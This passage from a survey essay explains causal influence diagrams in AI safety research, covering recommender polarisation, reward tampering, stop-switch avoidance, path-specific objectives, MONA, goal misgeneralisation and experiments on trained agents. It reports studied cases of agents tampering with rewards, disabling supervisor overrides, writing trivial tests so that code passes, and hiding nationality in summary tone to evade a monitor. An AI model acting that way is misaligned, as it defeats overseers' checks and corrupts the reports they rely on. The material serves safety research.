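In the last row, the click model was trained on data from people whose opinions the feeds had already changed. Its predictions for the political feed therefore include the clicks that polarisation brings, so the recommender behaves just as it did before the redesign. This can happen even when only some of the data is contaminated. If a share $s$ of the training records for each feed comes from people who had followed it, the political feed's predicted advantage is $-0.02 + 0.10s$, which is positive once $s$ exceeds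 a fifth.

The graphical test doesn't detect this problem. Once the designers have frozen the click model, changes to the present user's opinions can't affect its output, so no path runs from posts through those opinions to the reward. The test correctly shows that the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. Polarisation is now a side effect, but the recommender chooses the feed that causes it because polarisation led to clicks in the past.

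If the designers keep retraining the click model on new records, they restore a path from posts to predicted clicks. Posts influence users' opinions, opinions influence the recorded clicks, and the records change the click model's later predictions. A recommender trained to maximise predicted clicks over many months could then gain by changing its users' opinions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. This excludes the effect of the other posts in a series, but designers would still need people whose opinions earlier feeds hadn't changed, and a service that has run for years may have few of them. The designers know which program computes the reward, but they have to find out what that program has learned.

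### Protecting the reward itself

The redesign also assumes that the recommender can't alter the click model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. It adds a variable $\Theta_t$ for the reward function that the system actually runs at time $t$, which the agent's actions can affect. The agent receives the reward $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the environment. A path now runs from an action through the next reward function to the next reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function.

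The test case is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past a user corrects the mistake. The grid also has two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent that plans perfectly sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

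One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

A later reward function then has no direct effect on the score of a present plan. But it can still have an indirect effect, because the agent will choose its later actions with whatever reward function it has by then. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to keep its present reward function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The designers can instead make the agent plan as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions, which removes the indirect path. The agent then has no incentive to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds.

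| How the agent plans | Path through later reward functions | Behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will receive | direct | switches both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, expecting later ones to guide its later actions | through its own later actions | avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if that function would guide all later actions | none | accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |

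The world is the same in all three rows. Programmers choose how the agent plans, and that choice determines the path. This is good evidence that causal structure often follows from design choices.

The third row still depends on the absence of two arrows. The reward at a given time must depend only on the state of the environment, and designers can arrange that. The reward function must also have no direct effect on the environment, which designers can't fully control. If other people or systems can see the reward function, an agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues concede that such assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts, and recommend that designers judge case by case how much that matters.

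An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself, for example by putting a picture in front of a camera. One proposal is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, because an agent that has covered the camera can still remember what was there. But the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent could collect reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

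### Learning rules and overridden actions

The choice of learning algorithm can determine whether an agent resists its supervisors. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action sometimes differs from the one executed, perhaps because a person overrides it or a motor fails. It diagrams the problem the algorithm solves, and this diagram may differ from that of the real environment.

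Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for crossing a corridor, but half the time a supervisor stops it midway and it gets nothing. The robot can disable the stop switch first, which reduces its reward by 1. Its average reward is 5 if it leaves the switch on and 9 if it disables the switch.

Q-learning doesn't produce these figures. It values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the *best* action available next. In the corridor, the best action is to keep going, which is worth 10, so Q-learning assigns 10 to entering the corridor however often the supervisor steps in. Disabling the switch first is worth 9, so the robot doesn't disable it. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the best one. Programmers can take that action from the robot's policy or from the record of what the robot did.

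| Learning rule | Value of entering at once | Value of disabling the switch first | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare whole policies by the reward they earn | 5 | 9 | disables the switch |
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | enters |
| Sarsa, next action taken from the policy | 10 | 9 | enters |
| Sarsa, next action taken from the record | 5 | 9 | disables the switch |

Langlois and Everitt prove the general versions of these results. An agent that satisfies the Q-learning equations behaves optimally for an environment without overrides, even though it trained with them. The agent's diagram has no path by which it could gain from avoiding an override. An algorithm that compares whole policies has an incentive to steer towards states with less supervision and to choose policies that don't trigger an override, for instance by looking harmless to an overseer who inspects them. The results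 describe what each algorithm converges to, and the paper's experiments are consistent with them.

Whether the robot should ignore an interruption depends on what causes it, but Q-learning treats a supervisor's override and a broken wheel the same way. If the corridor had a rough floor that broke the robot's wheels half the time, and a detour around it cost 1, Q-learning would still value entering the corridor at 10 and would never learn to take the detour.

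These arrows follow from design choices, but they would be easy to get wrong. The two versions of Sarsa differ only in where one step of the update gets its next action. A modeller who knew about the robot, the corridor, the supervisor and the reward, but not that detail, couldn't tell which diagram to draw.

### Objectives that ignore one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the recommender's redesign into a general method. Designers mark part of the environment as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a suitable reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are one example. The agent then maximises the utility that an action $a$ would bring if the delicate part, $\mathbf{Z}$, developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$:

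$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Since $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on the action under consideration, the agent gains nothing in this calculation by changing $\mathbf{Z}$.

Suppose the default in the feeds example is the apolitical feed. Both feeds are then scored as if only 10% of users were polarised, so the apolitical feed gets 0.34 and the political one 0.32. The redesign with a frozen click model is a simpler version of this method that holds opinions at their starting values.

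In the paper's smallest experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream. A long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate each plan's reward as if the person stayed on the path. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. If a random action by the agent happens to knock the person into the river, the agent then takes the short path, which is now clear.

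They also tested a simulated recommendation service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of neural networks recommended the articles, and every few steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. Users became more interested in whatever the service showed them, so a network could gain by making its users more predictable. They ran the simulation 100 times for each method. When they scored the networks as if preferences had developed without the networks' influence, preferences drifted more slowly and recommendations stayed about as accurate.

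But preferences still drifted. Even a network that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because people in this simulation come to like what they see. The designers had removed the incentive but not the arrow from articles to preferences. Carey's condition that the variable be robust to unintentional influence applies here too, and Farquhar and colleagues consider this hard to prove.

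The method also needs an estimate of how $\mathbf{Z}$ would have developed under the default. Beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't supply this estimate without further assumptions, because nobody can show a person one feed while giving them the opinions that another would have produced. Designers therefore need a simulator or a rule of thumb. A poor estimate still removes the incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but the agent may make poor choices because it is planning for users who differ from the real ones.

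### MONA

The largest experiments in this line of work concern agents that act over several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent follows an undesired plan whose steps earn a high reward only in combination. For example, an early step might weaken the check that a later step has to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits early actions with later rewards.

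MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits an action only with its immediate reward, $r^I$, and with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, $r^A$:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right)$$

The agent can still take part in long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

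Three experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Two of them use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In these two experiments, the methods receive the same rewards and differ only in whether training passes the second step's reward back to the first.

In the first task, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on those tests. The researchers trained ten copies with each method.

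In the second task, the model removes an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then accepts or rejects the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision 100% of the time, while whether the applicant's income exceeds their expenses predicts it only 70%. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Over five runs with each method, both versions learned to avoid the penalty, which stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Yet the ordinary version scored higher than is possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary version's performance fell sharply, while the MONA version's didn't change. The ordinary version had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant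 than for an English one.

The third experiment uses a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good performance without cheating.

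These tests are small, and the researchers built each environment to contain a tempting multi-step hack. In a fourth environment, a series of auctions, ordinary training never settled on the collusion they expected, so the comparison was inconclusive. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, partly because it also stops an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

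Farquhar and colleagues make limited use of causal influence diagrams. They draw one for each method and apply the 2021 test for instrumental control incentives in a proof of a few lines. Under ordinary training, paths run from an action through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes for that action, so the paths end at the immediate reward and the approval. Farquhar and colleagues state as a theorem that the ordinary agent has incentives to control all later states and rewards, but its diagram shows only that such incentives are possible. A diagram can prove the theorem's other claim, that MONA removes incentives.

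The training method doesn't use a diagram, and the experimental results don't depend on the theorem. The diagram adds an explanation that also covers untested tasks, provided that the approval doesn't depend on what happens later.

That condition failed in another version of the loan task. The researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the copy's loan decision as the approval, rather than judging the summary directly. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again, because the frozen copy picked up on their tone. A diagram of this version needs a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval, and the test would flag that path. A designer who thought of the approval as "the overseer's opinion" could easily leave it out.

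### When the trained system has a different goal

The methods described so far all change the training reward, which the diagram represents as a utility node. Once training ends, the system often receives no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls the utility of such a system a kind of fiction, but holds that the system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, an assumption that critics dispute.

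In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it. The resulting system may pursue reward, but it may equally pursue something that accompanied reward during training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

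The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a second case, which involves instrumental control directly. Agents in an experiment used keys to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys. With ten keys and five chests, for example, the diagram has a path from the agent's actions through keys to reward, but a sixth key adds nothing to the reward. An analyst who knew every arrow and number in the diagram would expect an optimal agent to stop at five keys.

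Training a system with correct rewards doesn't determine which goal it learns. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, from labels that are always right. It might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what a human engineer would think of it. Both goals lead to the same answers on every training example, but to different answers on code written to fool engineers. So the designers know the whole training diagram but still don't know which utility node to draw for the system they release.

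Defenders of the diagrams can reply, as before, that optimal behaviour is a limiting case which systems approach as they become more capable.

Some recent evidence supports this. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured how readily language models gave up a familiar action after it failed. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as their training text would lead one to expect. Afterwards, they switched more often when switching increased reward and less often when it didn't, which brought them closer to the optimal policy in both cases.

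But in the same experiments, when switching was rare in the original training text, reinforcement learning didn't discover it and made it rarer still, because training can reward only the actions that a system tries. The MONA researchers found something similar by accident when, in one run of the loan task, they reversed the monitor's sign, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. An optimal agent would have started to mention it, but the ordinary model kept hiding it in the tone of its summaries, probably because it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

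Even a system that reaches the limit may have the wrong goal. If two goals lead to the same best actions in every training situation, more training of the same kind can't separate them, because a system with either goal already earns the maximum reward. Designers have to add situations in which the goals lead to different best actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that goal misgeneralisation is less likely when training favours situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable reward. An agent that heads for the coin's usual place falls far short in levels where the coin is elsewhere, so training would include more of those levels.

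The objection therefore weakens a diagram's negative conclusions as well as its positive ones. When no path runs from posts through opinions to the reward, training gives the recommender no reason to influence opinions. But a recommender that already tended to influence them, perhaps from earlier training on actual clicks, might continue to do so. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes the incentive reinforcement learning creates but can't rule out hacks that come from a "character" the model already has. Everitt and colleagues also limit their analysis of reward tampering to the training objective and leave aside what the trained system might optimise.

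### Barriers that may not hold

Designers also leave out an arrow when they have built something to block it, such as a read-only file or a test environment with no internet connection. Each omission is a claim that the barrier will work against this agent, which the design alone does not establish. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI described how its agents reached outside systems during testing in July 2026.

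A barrier around the reward function removes the arrow from the agent's actions to that function, but a more capable agent may find a way to restore it. Changing the agent's objective cuts the path at a later point. An agent that judges its plans by its present reward function may still be able to alter later ones, but it doesn't use them to judge those plans. Everitt and colleagues prefer changing the objective because they don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. A designer who relies on a barrier can still draw the blocked arrow, as with any other doubtful arrow, to see whether the agent might gain from breaking through.

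## Can the diagram be found by experiment or built by algorithm?

Designers know the arrows they build themselves, but many incentives also run through people, markets or software flaws that nobody designed. Some researchers look for these arrows by experiment, changing one part of a system at a time and recording how the rest responds. Others have a program draw the diagram from a description of the task or an existing causal graph.

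### Agents as systems that adapt

In all the diagrams so far, a modeller decided which nodes were decisions and which were utilities. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find these nodes by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

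By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent either. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually stays the same when its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the whole training process as the agent.

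The diagram can represent this kind of adaptation if every variable $X$ has an extra parent, the mechanism variable $\tilde X$, which stands for the way $X$ depends on its other causes. For a decision $D$, the mechanism variable $\tilde D$ is the agent's decision rule. An arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ means that the agent would choose a different rule if $X$ depended differently on its other causes.

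Suppose an agent plays the same short game many times and learns only from earlier rounds. An experimenter can intervene on $\tilde X$ by changing how $X$ works in every round, which gives the agent a chance to adapt. For an ordinary intervention on $X$, the experimenter changes $X$ in a single round after the agent has finished learning, when it can no longer adapt.

### Finding a mouse's objective

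Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position ($X$) is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets a utility ($U$) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what an optimal mouse does when an experimenter changes the ice or the position of the cheese and lets the mouse learn again.

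| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | right |

The procedure doesn't assume that the mouse is an agent or that it wants cheese. It starts with six variables, which are $D$, $X$, $U$ and their mechanisms, and works as follows:

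1. For each ordered pair of variables, fix the other four, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Changing the ice also changes the rule, so there is one from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. Changing the mouse's rule doesn't affect the ice, so no arrow runs the other way.
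2. For each arrow into $\tilde D$, check whether the mouse cares about the variable for its own sake. To test position, hand out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut off and the arrow from $\tilde U$ passes the check.
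3. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If a coin decides where the mouse ends up, its choice has no effect, and moving the cheese no longer changes its rule. The arrow from $\tilde U$ passes this check too.
4. An arrow that passes both checks runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. Here that makes $U$ the utility and $D$ the decision. $X$ is neither, so it is a structure node.

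The result is the diagram a modeller would have drawn, with arrows from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$. If a system has several decisions and utilities, the procedure treats those connected by such arrows as belonging to the same agent.

### Diagrams that the method corrects

Kenton and colleagues apply the method to three earlier diagrams, mostly as a thought experiment. One shows the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. If its designers trained the click model on data from past users, a change in how posts affect opinions would have changed that data, and with it the click model and the recommender. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism of influenced opinions to the mechanism of the reward, and another runs from the mechanism of the reward to the recommender's policy.

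In the earlier feeds example, the recommender chose the political feed when its click model was trained on data from people who had followed the feeds. If the feeds had never polarised anyone, those people would have clicked on 30% of political posts and 32% of apolitical ones, and the recommender would have chosen the apolitical feed. So its choice depends on its effect on opinions, even though the ordinary diagram has no path from opinions to reward.

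Everitt, a co-author of both papers, had used the ordinary diagram in 2021 to argue that the redesign removed the incentive. The two analyses test different things. The 2021 definition depends on whether the recommender would gain by changing this user's opinions while the click model stays as it is, and it wouldn't. The adaptation test depends on whether the designers would have ended up with a different recommender if people had reacted differently to posts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are trustworthy only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. The ordinary diagram doesn't show whether a system meets this further condition.

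The experiments could also correct a diagram of an actor-critic system. A modeller might draw the critic as the only agent, treat the actor as part of its environment, and conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world. The experiments would show two agents, because the critic adapts to changes in how the state works and the actor adapts to the critic. The 2021 tests cover only one agent, so they don't apply to the two-agent diagram. Kenton and colleagues also show a simpler diagram that leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent. This diagram is accurate too, and it admits an incentive to control the state.

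The remaining correction is to the diagram of the robot whose supervisor can override its actions. Langlois and Everitt had drawn an information link from the override to the robot's policy, which could be read to mean that the robot sees the override before it acts. In the corrected diagram, the robot observes only the current state, and the arrow from the override goes to its decision rule.

### What the experiments require

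Five assumptions must hold for the procedure to recover the true diagram. Agents must behave optimally after every change to a mechanism. They must break ties consistently, so that they don't switch decision rules for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make each variable follow any deterministic function of its causes. Only decision rules may adapt in the way that steps 2 and 3 detect. Chains of decisions and the utilities they affect must not link different agents, and every agent must have at least one decision and one utility.

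Kenton and colleagues give two cases where the last assumption fails. When a robot and the person it helps share a utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent. If one agent's choice affects its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves, the procedure doesn't classify that choice as a decision.

The requirement to control every mechanism is much harder to meet for the recommender than for the mouse. To test whether the recommender adapts to the way posts influence people, the experimenter would have to change how people react to posts and then retrain the recommender. This is feasible in a software simulation, but the simulation contains a rule for how posts affect simulated users. The experiment could show that the recommender exploits this rule, but not whether real users follow it.

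The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the mouse's diagram left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as the utility. If it left out the choice to go left or right, the procedure would label the position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues advise including only variables and mechanisms that someone knows how to measure and change.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and others, raises a deeper problem. It says that *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott also co-wrote, never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Researchers can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version. The 2024 paper also describes the procedure as theoretical rather than practical.

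Everitt might not regard that last point as an objection. When Kenton announced the work on the Alignment Forum, Everitt commented that its main value was conceptual clarification and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". On this view, a modeller can use the procedure to understand what an arrow means and which experiment would settle a dispute about it, even if nobody runs the experiment.

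### Experiments on trained agents

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind had already run simpler experiments on finished agents. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), they treated agents in six small grid worlds as black boxes. They used a simulator that could rewind a run, change one thing and let the agent continue. They then estimated the probabilities in a small causal model, typically from 1,000 runs.

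In one experiment, an agent walks down a corridor with a grass or sand floor and turns left or right to collect a pill. The researchers trained agent A in mazes where the floor always indicated the side with the pill, and agent B in mazes where the floor and the pill varied independently. In mazes of the first kind, both agents collected the pill in more than 98% of runs, so an observer could not have told them apart. When the researchers moved the pill without changing the floor, agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, but agent A found it only about half the time because it was following the floor.

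The table gives the other five experiments.

| Question | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does an agent remember a cue, or keep track of it by staying near one wall? | They pushed the agent to the opposite wall | An agent with internal memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. An agent without it did so 11% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other |
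| Can an agent find a reward anywhere in a room? | They moved the reward | An agent that had trained only with rewards in the south found 99% of those there, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north |
| An agent took a red reward. Would it have done so if a different gate had been open? | Nothing. They used two reference agents, one that prefers red and one that prefers green | It would have taken the red reward with an estimated probability of 0.99 |
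| Which of two agents leads, and which imitates it? | They forced the red agent to step left | If the blue agent stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Does an agent fetch a key because a door is closed? | They opened or closed the door | One agent fetched the key almost every time the door was closed and half the time it was open. Another almost always fetched it |

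These experiments answer a different question from the mouse experiment. The researchers didn't retrain the agents after each change, so they learned what a finished policy responds to, not what the training process would adapt to. A diagram of agent A's training rules out a response incentive on the floor, because the floor adds no information once the agent can see the pill. But a policy that followed the floor did just as well in the training mazes, and only an experiment on the trained agent could reveal that training had produced such a policy.

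The method works only if the analyst thinks of the right thing to change. In the maze, the floor was an obvious thing to test, but Déletang and colleagues don't expect the choice to be obvious in general. They describe the work as labour-intensive and say it is unclear how to scale it up. They didn't calculate how uncertain their estimates were, and warn that a small sample could lead an analyst to underestimate the chance of failure. They could answer the question about the gate from a single run only because they assumed that the agent was one of two types they had already studied.

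### The agent's own model of the world

A correct diagram of the world can still give wrong predictions about an agent with mistaken beliefs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such mistakes must be small for agents that adapt well enough. They consider an agent that keeps its expected utility within an amount $\delta$ of the best possible after each of a large set of changes $\sigma$ to its environment:

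$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Here $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy after the change and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the optimal one. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. If $\delta$ is zero, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. If $\delta$ is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$. The theorem has several conditions:

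- The agent makes a single decision, which doesn't influence any variable that affects its utility.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that adapting requires some knowledge of them.
- The agent copes with every local change to every environment variable, and with random mixtures of such changes. A local change alters a variable's value by a fixed rule, for example by setting it to a constant or reversing it.
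- The observer knows the utility function, and the set of variables includes all common causes, although the agent needn't observe them all.

The result also excludes some finely balanced environments, in which a variable influences the others but never affects expected utility.

The grade predictor shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose someone tells it that every applicant now attends school A and that a clerk will change a random share $r$ of all grades to "low". Without the clerk, 80% of the grades would be high, so predicting "high" is right with probability $0.8(1-r)$. An optimal predictor switches to "low" when this falls below 0.5, at $r = 0.375$. An observer who doesn't know the 80% figure can calculate it from the switching point as $0.5/(1 - 0.375) = 0.8$.

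The observer can repeat this for school B, where 30% would earn high grades, with a clerk who sets some of the grades to "high". The program switches when the clerk does this to about 28.6% of the grades. Because assigning everyone to a different school changes the grades, the school must be a cause of grades. If it only shared a cause with them, the observer would have found the same share of high grades for both schools.

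Now suppose the program may fall short of the best accuracy by up to 0.1. For school A, it could then switch anywhere between $r = 0.3125$ and $r = 0.4375$, and the observer's estimate could be anything from 73% to 89%. If the true figures for the two schools were 80% and 78%, the observer couldn't tell whether the school had any effect. Richens and Everitt note more generally that as $\delta$ grows, the recovered graph may leave out weak arrows.

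The observer can tell the program about a change and read its prediction without reassigning any students. But the inference depends on knowing that the program would predict well after such a change. To test that, the observer would have to make the change, and could then measure its effect on grades directly. An observer who can't test the program has to assume that it would predict well.

The theorem requires that the decision not influence the environment, which also excludes the recommender and every other system with an instrumental control incentive on part of its environment. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such systems, because they use the condition mainly to simplify the proofs. When an observer has too little evidence to recover the model, the bounds that Bellot and colleagues derived from behaviour may still rule out some decisions.

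### What general agents must know

A follow-up paper covers agents whose actions do affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from any other. An agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An observer who knows only the policy can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

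$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent's first action shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down $P$. If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If $P$ is 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.015, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

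The bound is not useful for agents that pursue only one-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent needs no world model for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model still had a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

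*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no general agent performs equally well on all goals. It certifies what an agent has learned about the world one transition at a time, using goals whose highest possible chance of success depends on only one transition probability. An agent's skill at those goals shows how well it has learned that probability.

Richens and colleagues point out that even a perfect transition model doesn't show the causal direction between two variables within the same time step. For example, Model A of the recommender and its reversed version fit the same data. If one time step covers both opinions and clicks, an agent could achieve every goal equally well without knowing which version is true. An agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with changes to the environment than to cope with new goals.

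Both theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses such a model when it plans. They also describe what a capable agent must have learned, so they offer little help to designers who want to check a diagram before they train the system.

### Diagrams drawn by language models

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw its own diagram before it starts a task. The model reads its instructions and a list of available actions, then calls functions based on the PyCID library to add nodes and arrows. Another function checks for structural errors such as cycles and disconnected parts. The program then turns the diagram into text and puts it at the start of the model's prompt, with instructions to consider the likely outcomes before acting. After each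 step, the model can revise the diagram.

In a simple example, a coding agent receives a script and decides whether to run it. The diagram has one utility node for helpfulness and one for safety, and both depend on the decision and on what the script does.

The researchers tested four language models from 2024. One benchmark, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which running code would cause harm, for instance by deleting sensitive files. The table compares the diagrams with a basic prompt and with the benchmark's own safety prompt.

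| Model | Refused: basic prompt | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Harm succeeded: basic prompt | Harm succeeded: safety prompt | Harm succeeded: diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 70% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 73% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 64% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 73% | 60% | 52% |

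On a set of risky smartphone tasks, the diagrams raised GPT-4o's refusal rate by 54 percentage points compared with a safety prompt. Success on harmless tasks fell by up to 14% for GPT-4o and Claude, mostly because the agents asked for permission before reading text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up in one. Hahm and colleagues found less improvement over existing safety prompts on a third benchmark, AgentHarm.

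The results show that the diagrams made these agents more cautious, but not that the diagrams were right. The language model supplies the causal knowledge in place of a human modeller, so its errors carry over into the diagram. The checking function can detect a cycle but not a false or missing arrow. If the model misses that a script leaks data, it will draw a diagram without that path, and the diagram will pass the check. The refusal rates also don't show how much the arrows matter, since a list of possible harms might have had a similar effect. The method doesn't apply the graphical tests for incentives, because the model only reads the diagram as part of its prompt.

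### Placing utility nodes on a given graph

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, starts from a causal graph that someone has already drawn. The remaining task is to decide which variables the utility depends on and when it is a sum of separate parts. Vassend defines the value of $x$ given $y$ as what $x$ adds once $y$ is in place:

$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$$

Vassend then proposes a rule for how causes should constrain values. Once we take a variable's direct effects as given, no other variable should change how we value it, except perhaps those upstream of it. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and a patient may have a risk factor for that reaction. If we know whether the symptoms will improve and whether the reaction will occur, the risk factor shouldn't change how we value giving the drug. He uses this rule in an algorithm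 that builds an influence diagram from the graph.

The rule applies only if the graph includes every effect that two of its variables share. Vassend's example is orange juice and a medicine. Suppose the juice is worth 2 and the medicine 10. If they don't interact, having both is worth 12, and the juice adds 2 with or without the medicine. If together they cause a side effect that costs 8, having both is worth 4, and adding the juice to the medicine changes the value by $4 - 10 = -6$. A graph that omits the side effect would wrongly support treating the two values as separate.

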